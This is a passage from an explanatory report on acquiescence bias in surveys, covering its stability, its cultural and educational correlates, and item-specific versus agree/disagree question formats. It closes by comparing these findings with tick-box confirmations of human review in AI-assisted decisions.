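The connection is weak in either case. Trust explained about 5 percent of the variation in people's choices, and the correlations in Studies 3 to 5 (.13 to .17) were smaller than those in the questionnaire studies. Posten and Steinmetz suggest they were smaller because people took more care when their answers had consequences. That could apply to the film reviewers' bonuses, but hardly to a choice between two numbered advertisements. The questionnaire correlations may instead have been larger because trusting people really hold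 more favorable views of themselves and others.

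## Do some people and cultures agree more than others?

Posten and Steinmetz found only a weak link between trust and agreement, but trust is just one trait. Krosnick says the prevailing explanation among psychologists is that some people are agreeable in all their dealings with others, perhaps partly for genetic reasons, and treat questionnaires the same way. Other researchers have made a similar claim about whole cultures that value politeness or harmony. If agreement is a habit, the same people should agree readily on different topics and years apart.

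### How long does the tendency last?

In Krosnick's review, the correlation between people's tendency to agree at one time and their tendency later is about .75 over one month, .67 over four months and .35 over four years. If scores follow a bell curve, about 77 percent of the people in the half that agrees more today would still be in that half a month later. After four years, 61 percent would be, compared with 50 percent by chance.

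Newer studies suggest that the tendency fades more slowly. In *Time Stability of Acquiescence as Estimated by Manifest and Latent Approaches*, Havan, Kohút and Halama (2022) gave 443 Slovak adults a 60-item personality questionnaire in November 2018 and again in October 2020. The questionnaire was balanced, so each person's average answer, before reversing any items, measured their tendency to agree. These averages correlated at .50 across the two years, or .55 when a statistical model separated the tendency from the traits and from random error. Havan and colleagues also cite Billiet and Davidov's finding of a .56 correlation over four years, well above Krosnick's average.

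People's tendency to agree was partly stable, but less so than the personality traits the questionnaire was designed to measure. In the Slovak data, simple scores for traits such as compassion and sociability correlated at .57 to .77 over the same period, and at .78 to .92 in the statistical model.

### Does it carry over to other topics?

A person might readily agree with statements about politics year after year but be careful with statements about health. Krosnick reports that when people answer two sets of agree/disagree statements on different topics on the same occasion, their tendencies to agree with the two sets correlate at .34 on average. The figure is .37 for true/false questions but only .16 for yes/no questions.

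To interpret these figures, suppose that a person's tendency to agree on each set is the sum of a general disposition and something specific to that set, including random error. If the specific parts are unrelated and equally variable, then:

correlation between sets = variance of general disposition / (variance of general disposition + variance of specific part)

The correlation is therefore the share of the differences between people that the general disposition explains, which is about a third for agree/disagree statements and a sixth for yes/no questions. Even this share may include a passing mood, because people answered both sets on the same occasion. Krosnick cites evidence for such a mood in the finding that people's acquiescence is more similar on items that are closer together. But people who repeat their last rating to save effort would produce the same pattern.

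These correlations bear on the old dispute about whether acquiescence is a myth. Rorer was right that different measures of it agree poorly, but they do agree somewhat. *A new model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) lists several studies that found the tendency fairly stable across topics and over months or years, and others that found little consistency.

A person's tendency to agree may not carry over to factual questions. Havan, Kohút and Halama (2022), in *Domain and method-specificity of acquiescence estimated in different measures*, gave 414 people a personality questionnaire, two scales of attitudes to authority, immigrants and refugees, and a test of knowledge about the coronavirus. Acquiescence was consistent across the personality and attitude measures, but the researchers could not identify it in the knowledge test. They suggest that belief in conspiracy theories may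 have interfered, or that acquiescence works differently in such tests. If people answer "true" by default only about facts they don't know, a personality questionnaire would be a poor way to identify them.

### Personality and education

Acquiescence is only weakly linked to an agreeable personality. According to Krosnick, people who acquiesce tend to be more sociable, extraverted and cooperative, and more inclined to think that outside forces control their lives, but none of these relationships is especially strong. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* cites research linking acquiescence to agreeableness, but also to low self-confidence and low assertiveness. The link to low assertiveness is hard to reconcile with the link to extraversion, because psychologists usually count assertiveness as part of extraversion.

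Some of these relationships could also be circular, as on the F scale, if the personality questionnaires awarded points mainly for agreeing.

Education is more clearly related to acquiescence in representative surveys than in the online panels that Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein studied. Rammstedt, in *Quality of survey responses*, describes two German surveys, with 2,567 and 3,421 respondents, that included a ten-item personality test. The test measures each of five traits with two opposing items, such as "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". Less educated people agreed more on average across the ten items. Their answers also did not group into the five traits, because agreeing with both items in a pair weakens the negative correlation expected between the items.

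Rammstedt corrected for this by subtracting each person's average answer from all of their answers. Someone who averaged 3.5 and answered 5 on an item would get a corrected score of 1.5 for that item. After the correction, the five traits appeared at every level of education. Part of the improvement may come from the arithmetic, though, because each person's ten corrected answers must add up to zero. That alone makes the average correlation between the answers slightly negative (about −.11 if they vary equally).

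Poor reading skills can't explain the difference, because it also appeared in a telephone survey of 926 people, where interviewers read the items aloud. The difference does vary by country. Havan and colleagues note that an earlier comparison by Rammstedt and others found the usual pattern in Germany and the United States, with less educated people agreeing more, but found that they agreed less in the Czech Republic.

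### Two groups in one country

Kazakhstan is a useful place to test for cultural differences because two large ethnic groups live under the same government. Javeline (1999), in *Response Effects in Polite Cultures*, reports six experiments on the form of questions in a nationwide 1997 survey of 1,986 adults, about 47 percent of them Kazakh and 34 percent Russian. Both groups acquiesced, but the Kazakhs did so more.

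Researchers can compare acquiescence between groups that hold different opinions by varying the form of the question. Suppose that 70 percent of Kazakhs agree with a statement, but only 55 percent choose the same view when a balanced question presents both sides, while the figures for Russians are 60 and 52 percent. The statement form then adds 15 points among Kazakhs and 8 among Russians. A researcher who used only the statement would report that support for the view is 10 points higher among Kazakhs than among Russians, but the difference on the balanced question is 3 points.

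Javeline's title attributes the pattern to politeness, but the experiments varied the questions, not how polite people were. Kazakhs and Russians may also have differed in schooling or survey language. The result is good evidence that the groups differed in acquiescence, but weaker evidence about why they differed.

### Differences between countries

*Acquiescence response styles* (Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak, 2017) analyzed a representative survey of almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries. It measured acquiescence with six pairs of statements meant to be opposites. In one pair, the first statement was that it is better for a country if almost everyone shares the same customs, and the second was that it is better if there is a variety of religions.

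Differences between countries account for 15 percent of the variation in acquiescence, according to Rammstedt's later, more precise account of the study. The full model explains about 74 percent of that variation between countries, or 11 percent of the total, though their abstract attributes the full 15 percent to corruption and collectivism (a culture's emphasis on the group over the individual). Corruption was the strongest predictor, accounting by itself for 47 percent of the variation between countries, or 7 percent of the total. National wealth added nothing once the model included the other predictors.

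The other 85 percent of the variation was between people in the same country. Education and conservatism explained some of this, but the whole model explained only about a tenth. Knowing a person's nationality, schooling and politics therefore doesn't help much in predicting how readily they agree. The link with conservatism may also partly reflect real opinions, because the paired statements are not strict opposites. Someone can want their neighbors to share the same customs and still welcome several religions.

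Lechner and colleagues, in *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding* (2019), combined explanations that others had mostly studied separately. They proposed that the person, the interview and the culture influence acquiescence both by affecting how well people can process a question and by encouraging a deferential way of communicating. They tested this with World Values Survey answers from 90,347 people in 60 countries.

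Acquiescence was higher among people over 55, people with less education, and people who valued conformity and tradition. It was considerably higher in countries with strong norms of deference. The results for the interview itself were less clear. People agreed slightly less when they were interviewed in private, but this difference disappeared once Lechner and colleagues took account of who the respondents were. People who showed more interest agreed more, although satisficing theory predicts that they would think harder and agree less.

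Politics may explain part of the pattern. In *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009) averaged countries' scores on questionnaires about unrelated matters, such as anxiety, self-esteem and fairness at work. Across 41 countries, the averages were higher where people had fewer civil liberties (a correlation of −.52) and where democracy was less developed (−.63 on one index). Fischer and colleagues suggest that high scores might be a form of compliance. That would also fit the link with corruption, if people in both kinds of country have learned that disagreeing with strangers is risky. But high scores were also more common in poorer countries, and in countries that had scored badly on data quality in an earlier personality survey (−.50), so careless answers and poor translations could have contributed.

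### Real opinions in disguise

How consistent these national differences look depends on how researchers measure them. In 2004 Peter Smith estimated acquiescence from several international surveys by averaging answers to unrelated items, and found that most of the estimates correlated at .5 to .7. Fischer and colleagues compared every pair among 18 measures and found an average correlation of only .096. By the reasoning used for individuals above, a general national tendency to agree would explain only about a tenth of the differences between countries on a typical measure. Their significance test may also overstate the evidence that the correlation is above zero, because it treats the 153 pairs as independent although each measure appears in 17 of them.

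The higher figures may partly reflect real opinions, because none of the surveys in Smith's 2004 analysis included reversed items. Fischer and colleagues examined one common index of acquiescence, a country's average rating of the importance of several dozen values. In countries with higher averages, employees also felt more social pressure to stay with their employer (a correlation of .70). A high average may therefore mean that people care strongly about many values, not only that they tend to choose high ratings.

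In *The Way We Remember and Report*, an experiment on eyewitness memory, participants from sub-Saharan Africa scored higher than Western Europeans on all four parts of a questionnaire about cultural values, even the one measuring individualism, on which researchers would have expected the Europeans to score higher. The African participants were also less likely to say they were guessing or uncertain. The paper suggests that acquiescence might explain both results. That is plausible for the questionnaire, but people who deny guessing may simply be confident.

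### When a new answer format changes the pattern

If some cultures teach people to agree with whatever they read, the same cultures should show high acquiescence however the answer options are labelled. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues tested this in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (2016), with 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations.

Participants rated 19 statements, ten pointing in one direction and nine in the other, on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They also read short descriptions of 21 people, such as someone who likes thinking up new ideas, and rated how similar each person was to themselves. The descriptions covered values that tend to conflict, so Smith and colleagues treated a high average similarity rating as another form of acquiescence.

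The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−.01 among individuals and .11 among cultural groups). The table shows averages for some of the groups, on scales where 3.5 is the midpoint.

| Group | Agreement with statements | Similarity to people described |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peru, rural | 4.01 | 3.91 |
| Uganda, Baganda | 3.92 | 3.71 |
| United States, Hispanic | 3.54 | 4.39 |
| Thailand | 3.51 | 4.40 |
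| Japan, mainland | 3.50 | 3.55 |
| United States, Colorado | 3.49 | 3.94 |
| All participants | 3.63 | 4.08 |

The Baganda were among the groups most inclined to agree with statements, but less inclined than average to see themselves in the people described. Thai participants showed the opposite pattern.

Each measure was also linked to different cultural values. People agreed with statements more in groups that emphasized harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, as the usual account of polite or collectivist cultures would suggest. They saw themselves in the descriptions more in groups that emphasized self-reliance and consistency, which are closer to the opposite. Individuals' views of themselves mattered much less than their group's values. For example, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more similar to others agreed with statements only about 0.04 standard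 deviations more.

The mismatch could be because the formats asked about different things. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because participants who chose the extreme options in one format also tended to choose them in the other, and a difference in content should have disrupted that pattern too. But a count of extreme answers includes both ends of the scale, so it can't show whether people endorsed the descriptions sincerely. A person may sincerely value both creativity and tradition, even if the two sometimes conflict. The similarity ratings may therefore reflect people's real opinions better than the agreement ratings do.

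The results also don't fit a simple regional pattern. *Clusters of cultures* cites a study by van Herk and colleagues that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. But in Smith and colleagues' data, the two German groups averaged 3.61 and 3.56 for agreement with statements, higher than the two Italian groups (3.50 and 3.49). Rural Spaniards averaged 3.70 and urban Spaniards 3.45, a wider difference than the one between Germany and Italy. Smith and colleagues recruited many participants through personal networks, so these averages may not represent the countries well, but they are still a reason not to assume that a whole country shares one response style.

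### What balanced scales can separate

Suppose two countries answer a questionnaire about trust in government on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Half of the statements express trust and half express distrust. People in country A give the trusting statements an average of 4.2 and the distrustful ones 3.0. In country B, the averages are 3.9 and 2.7. If acquiescence raises both kinds of rating equally, then:

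opinion = (trusting average − distrustful average) / 2

acquiescence = (trusting average + distrustful average) / 2 − 3

Countries A and B both score 0.6 on opinion, but acquiescence is 0.6 in country A and 0.3 in country B. If the questionnaire had included only the statements expressing trust, country A would have appeared 0.3 points more trusting than country B.

This calculation separates opinion from acquiescence only if the translations are equally good. If the translator in country A made the distrustful statements milder, more people there might sincerely agree with them. Suppose this raised the average answer to those statements from 2.4 to 3.0. With a faithful translation, the same formulas would have given country A an opinion of 0.9 and an acquiescence of 0.3. The two countries would then differ only in how much they trust the government and not in acquiescence, the reverse of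 what the researcher concluded.

Balanced scales also can't show why one country agrees more than another. People in the country that agrees more may have less schooling, in which case the difference should shrink when researchers compare people with similar education. Interviewers there may read faster or ask more leading follow-up questions, so researchers would need to use the same procedures in both countries. To test the effect of language, they could randomly assign bilingual people to answer the questionnaire in one language or the other.

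Correcting for acquiescence sometimes works only partly. Rammstedt reports that in population surveys of 25,509 people in 18 countries, the ten-item personality test reproduced the five expected traits well enough in only one country. Subtracting each person's average answer raised that number to ten, so something other than a uniform tendency to agree must have caused problems in the other eight. Smith and colleagues warn that corrections can also remove real differences if a culture's way of answering is connected to the values the researcher wants to measure. *Response styles and personality traits* argues that national response styles are meaningful in themselves.

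### Latino respondents in the United States

Davis, Lee and colleagues tried to separate several of these explanations in *Individual-Level Cultural Factors and Use of Survey Response Styles*. They note that Latino respondents acquiesce more often than non-Latino white respondents and that the reasons are unknown. They looked for cultural explanations in telephone interviews with 1,296 Mexican American, Puerto Rican and Cuban American people.

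In 2011, Davis and others found that Mexican Americans who used more Spanish acquiesced more, but the importance they placed on preserving Mexican culture made no difference. Most of these respondents mainly spoke English, so a poor Spanish translation is unlikely to explain the result. But the 2019 study by Davis and others that found no effect of interviewers' characteristics also found more acquiescence among older and less educated respondents. People who use more Spanish may also differ in age and education.

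Patients who answer surveys in Spanish don't always give more favorable answers than those who answer in English. According to *How responding in Spanish affects CAHPS results*, some studies of a widely used American patient survey found that Hispanic respondents gave more positive answers than non-Hispanic white respondents, and others found the reverse. In an analysis by Setodji and colleagues, people who responded in English were more positive on seven of nine items. Reporting positively on a doctor differs from agreeing with a statement, but a general habit of pleasing the questioner should affect both.

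Wording can also change the size of a group difference. *The Influence of Item Characteristics on Acquiescence among Latino Survey Respondents* describes a telephone survey of 400 Latino and non-Latino white people that compared eight features of survey items. Only two were related to acquiescence. People acquiesced less when a statement contained a negation or was ambiguous, and this effect was strongest among younger, more educated and non-Latino white respondents. A questionnaire with many such statements would therefore tend to show a larger ethnic difference than one with few.

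The result for ambiguity doesn't fit well with satisficing theory, which predicts more agreement when a question is difficult. Rammstedt reports an experiment that does fit, in which 2,234 people in the United States and Britain acquiesced less when personality items were worded more simply. The two studies may have measured different things, since someone who can't tell what a statement means has a sincere reason not to agree with it.

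In a doctoral dissertation, Morales (2026) found that, in several rounds of a survey, an acquiescent response style predicted whether respondents would let researchers link their answers to Social Security records. It was unrelated to whether they agreed to physical measurements or gave biological samples. Latino respondents interviewed in English had different patterns of consent from those interviewed in Spanish. In recorded conversations between interviewers and respondents, people consented more often when the interviewer explained the request and when the respondent asked for clarification, and less often when they worried about confidentiality.

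A general habit of saying yes should have affected all three kinds of consent. Perhaps it didn't because permission to link records requires nothing further from the respondent, while a measurement or a sample requires them to do something immediately.

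## Do more specific questions get better answers than "agree or disagree"?

People may agree with a statement out of haste, deference or habit. An item-specific question, such as "How often do you feel sad?", avoids this because it contains no statement to agree with. But the answers may not be any more accurate than those to an agree-or-disagree question.

### One question asked both ways

A researcher can ask how far respondents agree that "My overall health is excellent". Or the researcher can ask "How would you rate your health?" and offer a list from "excellent" to "bad". Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, count seven mental steps for an agree-style question and four for an item-specific one. Someone whose health is good but not excellent would answer the agree-style question like this:

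1. Understand the statement.
2. Work out that the researcher wants to know how good their health is.
3. Judge their own health, perhaps as "good".
4. Place "good" on the range from excellent to bad.
5. Compare it with "excellent", the point named in the statement.
6. Decide whether the difference is small enough to agree.
7. Choose how strongly to agree or disagree.

With the item-specific question, the same person takes the first three steps and then picks "good" from the list.

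Item-specific questions take fewer steps to answer, but not necessarily less time. Dykema and colleagues found that people generally took longer to answer them than agree-disagree questions. One likely reason is that agree-disagree statements usually come in batches with identical options, which makes them easy to answer without much thought. A hurried respondent can tick "agree" and skip most of the seven steps a careful one would take.

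### What "disagree" can mean

Someone who disagrees that their health is excellent could be slightly unwell or dying. If the statement says "good" instead, they could also be in perfect health and find "good" too weak. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) lists several reasons a person might disagree with "I am generally a happy person". They may be unhappy, or neither happy nor unhappy. They may be happy 55 percent of the time and think that is too little for "generally", or happy all the time and think "generally" is too weak. A 2005 version of the paper gives the example of a man who disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her.

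"Strongly disagree" is also ambiguous, because some people use "strongly" to mean that they are at the far end of the scale and others to mean that they are sure. Someone who is sure that they are neither happy nor unhappy might strongly disagree with "I am happy", and the researcher would record them as very unhappy.

These ambiguities make answers noisier if people interpret the options differently from one question to the next. If each person instead sticks to their own interpretation, their answers to unrelated questions will resemble one another. A researcher could mistake this resemblance for acquiescence, even if nobody was inclined to agree.

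### People without an opinion

In 2005, Saris and colleagues raised the objection that item-specific questions may not help if people acquiesce mainly when they have no opinion. Such people might choose an answer at random instead.

Suppose 10 percent of people believe a rumor, 60 percent reject it and 30 percent have no view. If the people without a view answer "true" to everything, 40 percent will endorse the rumor when the statement says it is true, and 10 percent when the statement says it is false. If the question instead asks which of the two statements is true, and people without a view pick at random, 25 percent will choose the rumor. This removes default agreement, but 15 of those 25 points still come from people with no view. With the agree-style questions, a researcher could at least tell how many such people there were, because the 30-point gap between the two versions equals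 their share.

According to this argument, agree-style questions are useful because they group people without opinions together, so a researcher with a balanced scale can find them and adjust for them. Saris and colleagues replied in 2010 that balancing only moves acquiescent people to the middle of the scale, and that there is no reason to think they belong there.

If the objection is right and item-specific questions merely scatter people who would otherwise agree, the answers should contain a lot of random error, because people who choose at random often answer differently each time.

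### The European experiments

Saris and colleagues measured this error in four experiments in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in many countries. They used a multitrait-multimethod design, asking about several opinions ("traits") in several answer formats ("methods") to separate what people think from how they use a format. If answers on different subjects resemble one another more in the agree/disagree format than in other formats, the format is probably contributing to the resemblance.

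The model treats each answer as a mixture:

answer = h × stable part + random error

stable part = v × opinion + m × personal way of using the format

When researchers put the variables on a common scale, h² is the question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that is not random. Its validity, v², is the share of that non-random variation that reflects people's opinions. Multiplying the two gives the question's quality, the share of all the variation that reflects people's opinions.

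In a full design, each person would answer every question three times. Saris and colleagues asked each person only twice, about an hour apart, and assigned the second format at random. The table shows the range of average quality across the questions and scales in each experiment.

| Subject | Countries | Item-specific | Agree-style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | .74–.76 | .18–.40 |
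| The respondent's job | 10 | .76–.82 | .58–.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | .76–.89 | .44–.51 |
| The effects of immigration | 23 | .76–.81 | .21–.47 |

Adding answer options lowered the quality of the agree-style questions. For questions about the effects of immigration, average quality was about .45 with five options and .27 with eleven.

The third question about doctors, which the table leaves out, asked whether they keep the whole truth from their patients. The quality of the item-specific version was .21, compared with .48 for the statement that doctors "usually" do this and .20 for the statement that they "rarely" do. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know what doctors kept from them. If people without an answer choose at random, we would expect the item-specific version to do poorly, so the objection may be right about questions that people can't answer.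 Its prediction failed for the other questions. In one country, Belgium, the agree-style questions about work did much better than the item-specific ones.

The immigration figures probably exaggerate the advantage of item-specific questions. The item-specific version asked whether the country should admit many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the statements said it should admit "more". Someone happy with a high current level could choose "many" and still disagree with "more". Because all three statements contained "more", this difference in meaning would appear in the model as an effect of the format. The two versions match better in the experiment about work, where the advantage was only about .2.

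### Is acquiescence the reason?

The experiment about work also suggests that item-specific questions can be better for reasons unrelated to acquiescence. Validity was close to 1 in both formats, so the difference in quality came from random error. If some people had habitually said "true" more than others, validity should have been lower for the agree-style questions. Validity was lower for those questions in both immigration experiments, but Saris and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was acquiescence or people's own stable ways of interpreting the scale.

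In 2005, Saris and colleagues analyzed a Dutch election survey from 1998. Over the telephone, half of the respondents heard the statement that it is important that many citizens vote, and 91 percent agreed. The other half heard that it is not important, and 93 percent disagreed. The answers showed no sign of default agreement, yet the reliability of the two statements was only .46 and .36, compared with .88 for an item-specific question, so removing acquiescence can't explain the improvement. The extra mental steps that agree-disagree questions require might explain it, although respondents answered the item-specific question after the election, when some may have had firmer opinions.

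Estimates of quality also can't show how much an item-specific question reduces average agreement, because reliability and validity would stay the same if everybody agreed half a point more than they should. Comparing percentages doesn't show this either, because how many people choose "very important" or "strongly agree" depends on how extreme the labels sound.

These estimates do show how the format can distort relationships between opinions. One of the five-point immigration questions had a reliability of .74 and a validity of .65. Now take two opinions whose true correlation is −.3, and measure both with questions of this kind. If people carry the same habit from one question to the other, then:

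observed correlation = (−.3 × .74 × .65) + (.74 × .35) = −.14 + .26 = about .11

The two opinions would appear to go together when they are actually opposed, which is a realistic danger. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests on measures of dispositions such as populism and sexism, and finds that acquiescence can severely distort relationships and even reverse their direction.

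### Studies that found no advantage

In *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), Lelkes and Weiss compared agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones, using two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study. The questions measured political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics. Both formats were equally reliable and valid, and item-specific questions were no more valid even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree-disagree questions don't harm the data or item-specific questions don't fix acquiescence.

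The conflict with the European results is smaller than it looks. Lelkes and Weiss tested concurrent validity, which is whether answers are related to other measures as researchers would expect. Saris and colleagues use "validity" to mean that answers are free of habits connected with the format. A question can improve in one sense without improving in the other. But this difference in definitions can't explain why the two studies got different results for reliability.

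Dykema and colleagues even found an advantage for agree-style questions. They randomly assigned 64 people to one of two 11-item scales measuring trust in medical researchers. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to different items go together, was .85 for the agree-style scale and .60 for the item-specific one. Acquiescence probably doesn't explain the higher figure, because about half the statements expressed distrust, so people who agreed with everything would have lowered it. However, each group had only 32 people, and alpha doesn't measure random error in a single question, which is what Saris and colleagues measured. Neither scale was clearly better at predicting whether people would take part in medical research.

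The evidence favors item-specific questions more clearly on reliability than on validity. *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree disagree questions*, a 2022 review by Dykema and others, recommends them. In its tally, five studies found item-specific questions more reliable, two favored agree-style questions and two found no difference. On validity, three favored item-specific questions, six found no consistent difference and none favored agree-style questions. This tally gives a small test as much weight as an experiment in 23 countries, but the large experiments come from a small group of researchers. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* cites five sources for the higher quality of item-specific scales, and Saris, Revilla or Krosnick wrote or co-wrote four of them.

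### Choosing between two statements

Some beliefs don't fit on a scale. A rumor, for example, is either true or false, so asking how true it is makes little sense. For such beliefs, the American National Election Studies ask people to choose between two opposite statements, then ask how confident they are. The second question is useful because people who guessed can answer "not at all".

But the order of the options affects how confident people say they are. Hill and Roberts analyzed the 2020 survey, which randomly listed either "not at all" or "extremely" first. Among people who thought that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election, 32 percent were extremely confident when "extremely" came first and 24 percent when it came last. For 10 of the survey's 12 statements, a larger share of people were extremely confident when "extremely" came first, and for the other two the share was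 the same. Hill and Roberts call this acquiescence, but a preference for the first option explains it better, because the follow-up question contains no statement to agree with.

Hill and Roberts also tried multiple-choice questions. They replaced their true/false question about "death panels" with one asking which of three measures was part of the 2010 health care law: a ban on refusing people with existing illnesses, death panels, or the nationalization of health care. Compared with true/false estimates that they had corrected for acquiescence, fewer people endorsed the death panels rumor in the multiple-choice version, but more endorsed the rumor that Obama was born abroad.

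The other options may explain part of the drop for death panels. Of the people who had endorsed that rumor in the true/false question, 19.7 percent later chose nationalization. Some may have believed both rumors and had to pick one, and others may have found nationalization a better way to express their dislike of the law. Hill and Roberts conclude that neither format is clearly better, since nobody knows how many people really believe each rumor.

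### What disappears and what changes shape

When a question doesn't include a statement to agree or disagree with, people who habitually say yes have nothing to agree with. Respondents also have no claim to look for reasons to support, and no hint that the researcher believes it. A study of personality tests, *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, is consistent with this. Scores from a forced-choice test were unrelated to a measure of acquiescence, while scores from ordinary rating scales were slightly related to it. The measure of acquiescence was not very reliable, though, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The forced-choice test also didn't eliminate the effect of wanting to look good. Its agreeableness scores still correlated at .44 with socially desirable responding, compared with .60 on the rating scales.

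Rewording a question also doesn't give people knowledge they lack or make them want to think, which would limit how much it could improve confirmations in AI tools. Someone who would have agreed by default may now choose the first option, guess or give no answer. In the study by Dykema and colleagues, 10 percent of answers to the item-specific questions were missing, compared with 3 percent for the agree-style ones. Some of those missing answers may be an improvement, if they come from people who would otherwise have agreed with a statement they had no view on.

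Randomizing the order of the options keeps a preference for the first one from favoring one side, but guesses still make rare beliefs look more common than they are. In the 2020 election study, 706 of 7,242 people chose the statement that most scientific evidence shows childhood vaccines cause autism. If only one respondent in ten had picked a statement at random, guesses would account for about half of those answers.

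## How does "I have reviewed this recommendation" differ from a survey question?

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office uses an AI tool that recommends stopping a family's payments. The caseworker can't click "Continue" without ticking a box labelled "I have reviewed this recommendation". This agree-style confirmation resembles an agree-style survey question, because someone else wrote the statement and the caseworker is supposed to accept it. But the circumstances differ in ways that affect why people might tick the box when the statement isn't true.

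### What the user knows and what refusing costs

In surveys, some of the largest gaps between versions come from questions that hardly anyone can answer, but the caseworker usually knows whether they opened the family's file a few minutes ago. They also have little reason to treat the sentence as a clue to the right answer, as a survey respondent might, because whoever wrote it can't know what the caseworker did this morning.

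Sometimes the caseworker won't know whether they reviewed a recommendation. If they confirm forty together at the end of a shift, they may not remember which files they read. "Reviewed" can mean both opening the file and thinking about the case, and people report their thoughts less reliably, as Conrad and colleagues found in their interviews.

Refusing is also harder than in a survey. A respondent who disagrees that they enjoy socializing goes on to the next question. A caseworker who won't tick the box has to read the file, pass the case to someone else or leave it unfinished. Often the screen has no option to answer "no", so the only way to give an honest negative answer is to stop working on the case.

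Respondents also normally see a survey question only once, while the caseworker may see the same confirmation dozens of times a day, always in the same place. Rereading it tells them nothing new, and ticking the box can become part of the routine for opening the next case. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests rotating staff between tasks so that they don't act out of habit, and limiting how many cases they handle per shift.

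### Why organizations want the record

Organizations record confirmations partly because regulators want evidence that a person took part in a decision. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's site, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and override them. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage, an organization generally can't act on a match until two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. *Article 12* requires the logs of such systems to identify who checked the match. These rules take effect in December 2027. In Britain, the data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organizations to record how a person was involved in a decision, in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO doesn't accept occasional spot checks as a substitute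 for involvement in every significant decision.

None of these texts calls for a tick box, but a tick is an easy way to produce a record for every decision. Organizations also have a financial reason to want such a record. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber has appealed. But a record of ticks wouldn't protect a company whose staff don't actually review anything. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes European guidelines under which organizations can't avoid the rules "by fabricating human involvement".

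A confirmation can also make someone responsible for the outcome. For example, *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), a paper on AI peer review, includes a statement that its author reviewed and verified AI output and takes responsibility for the paper's claims. Nothing suggests that this statement is untrue, but it combines a report about the past, which can be false, with a commitment, which someone can make sincerely whether or not they reviewed anything. A caseworker might likewise understand the tick as a commitment to answer for the decision.

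An anonymous survey respondent has little to fear from giving a wrong answer. The caseworker might be disciplined for signing off on a wrongly stopped payment, which gives them a reason to be honest. But the mistake may not be discovered for a year, if ever, whereas their manager will notice this week if they fall behind. The threat of blame could therefore influence them less than a daily target does.

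### What logs can prove

An employer can often check a confirmation, whereas researchers can't look up whether someone really enjoys socializing. The software may record when the caseworker opened the file, how long it stayed open and when they ticked the box. The EDPS's suggestions include measuring how quickly staff react, recording every time they override the system and examining a sample of decisions, such as 10 percent.

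Logs are most useful for identifying reviews that can't have happened. In 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, using a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to internal documents that ProPublica examined. Many states require doctors to review patients' files before denying claims on medical grounds, as Becker's notes in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' sign-off was not evidence of a review.

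It is harder to prove that someone did review a case. A file can stay open for ten minutes while the caseworker is away, and a caseworker who reads a printed copy may leave no trace in the software. The EDPS also suggests planting errors to see whether staff notice them. A caseworker who accepts a planted error may have skipped the review, or may have looked at the case and been misled. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. They were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, even though they examined the images themselves.

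### Four reasons for an untrue tick

A log may show that a user ticked the box without reviewing the recommendation, but it doesn't show why. There are at least four possible reasons, and only two closely resemble acquiescence.

A user who clicks "I have reviewed this recommendation" may not have read the sentence. They may click only because they can't continue otherwise, and would have done so whatever it said. Survey respondents who don't read a question still have to choose between "true" and "false", so favoring "true" shows a lean toward agreement, but a user with only one box to click has no other answer to choose.

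Alternatively, the user may have a loose idea of what "reviewed" means. The ICO gives a recruitment example in *Meaningful human involvement*. An AI tool rates job candidates "red", "amber" or "green". The hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as fully automated decisions. But if the tool asked the manager to confirm "I have reviewed this candidate", they might tick the box sincerely, because they did look at the score.

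This resembles weak satisficing, because someone looking for a way to count what they did as a review of the candidate will probably find one. The same manager might also agree that they "have not reviewed this candidate properly", just as some survey respondents agree with two opposite statements. But the wording is also part of the problem, because the manager and the regulator disagree about what counts as a review.

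A user may also agree by default, reading and understanding the sentence but accepting it without asking whether it is true of this case. This is the closest match to acquiescence in a survey. It seems most likely when the user doesn't clearly remember whether they reviewed the recommendation, as when a caseworker confirms a whole day's cases at once.

Finally, the caseworker may know that the sentence is false and tick the box because they can't continue otherwise. Some survey respondents similarly agree out of courtesy with statements they think are wrong. But they risk only an awkward moment if they disagree, while the caseworker may be unable to finish their work.

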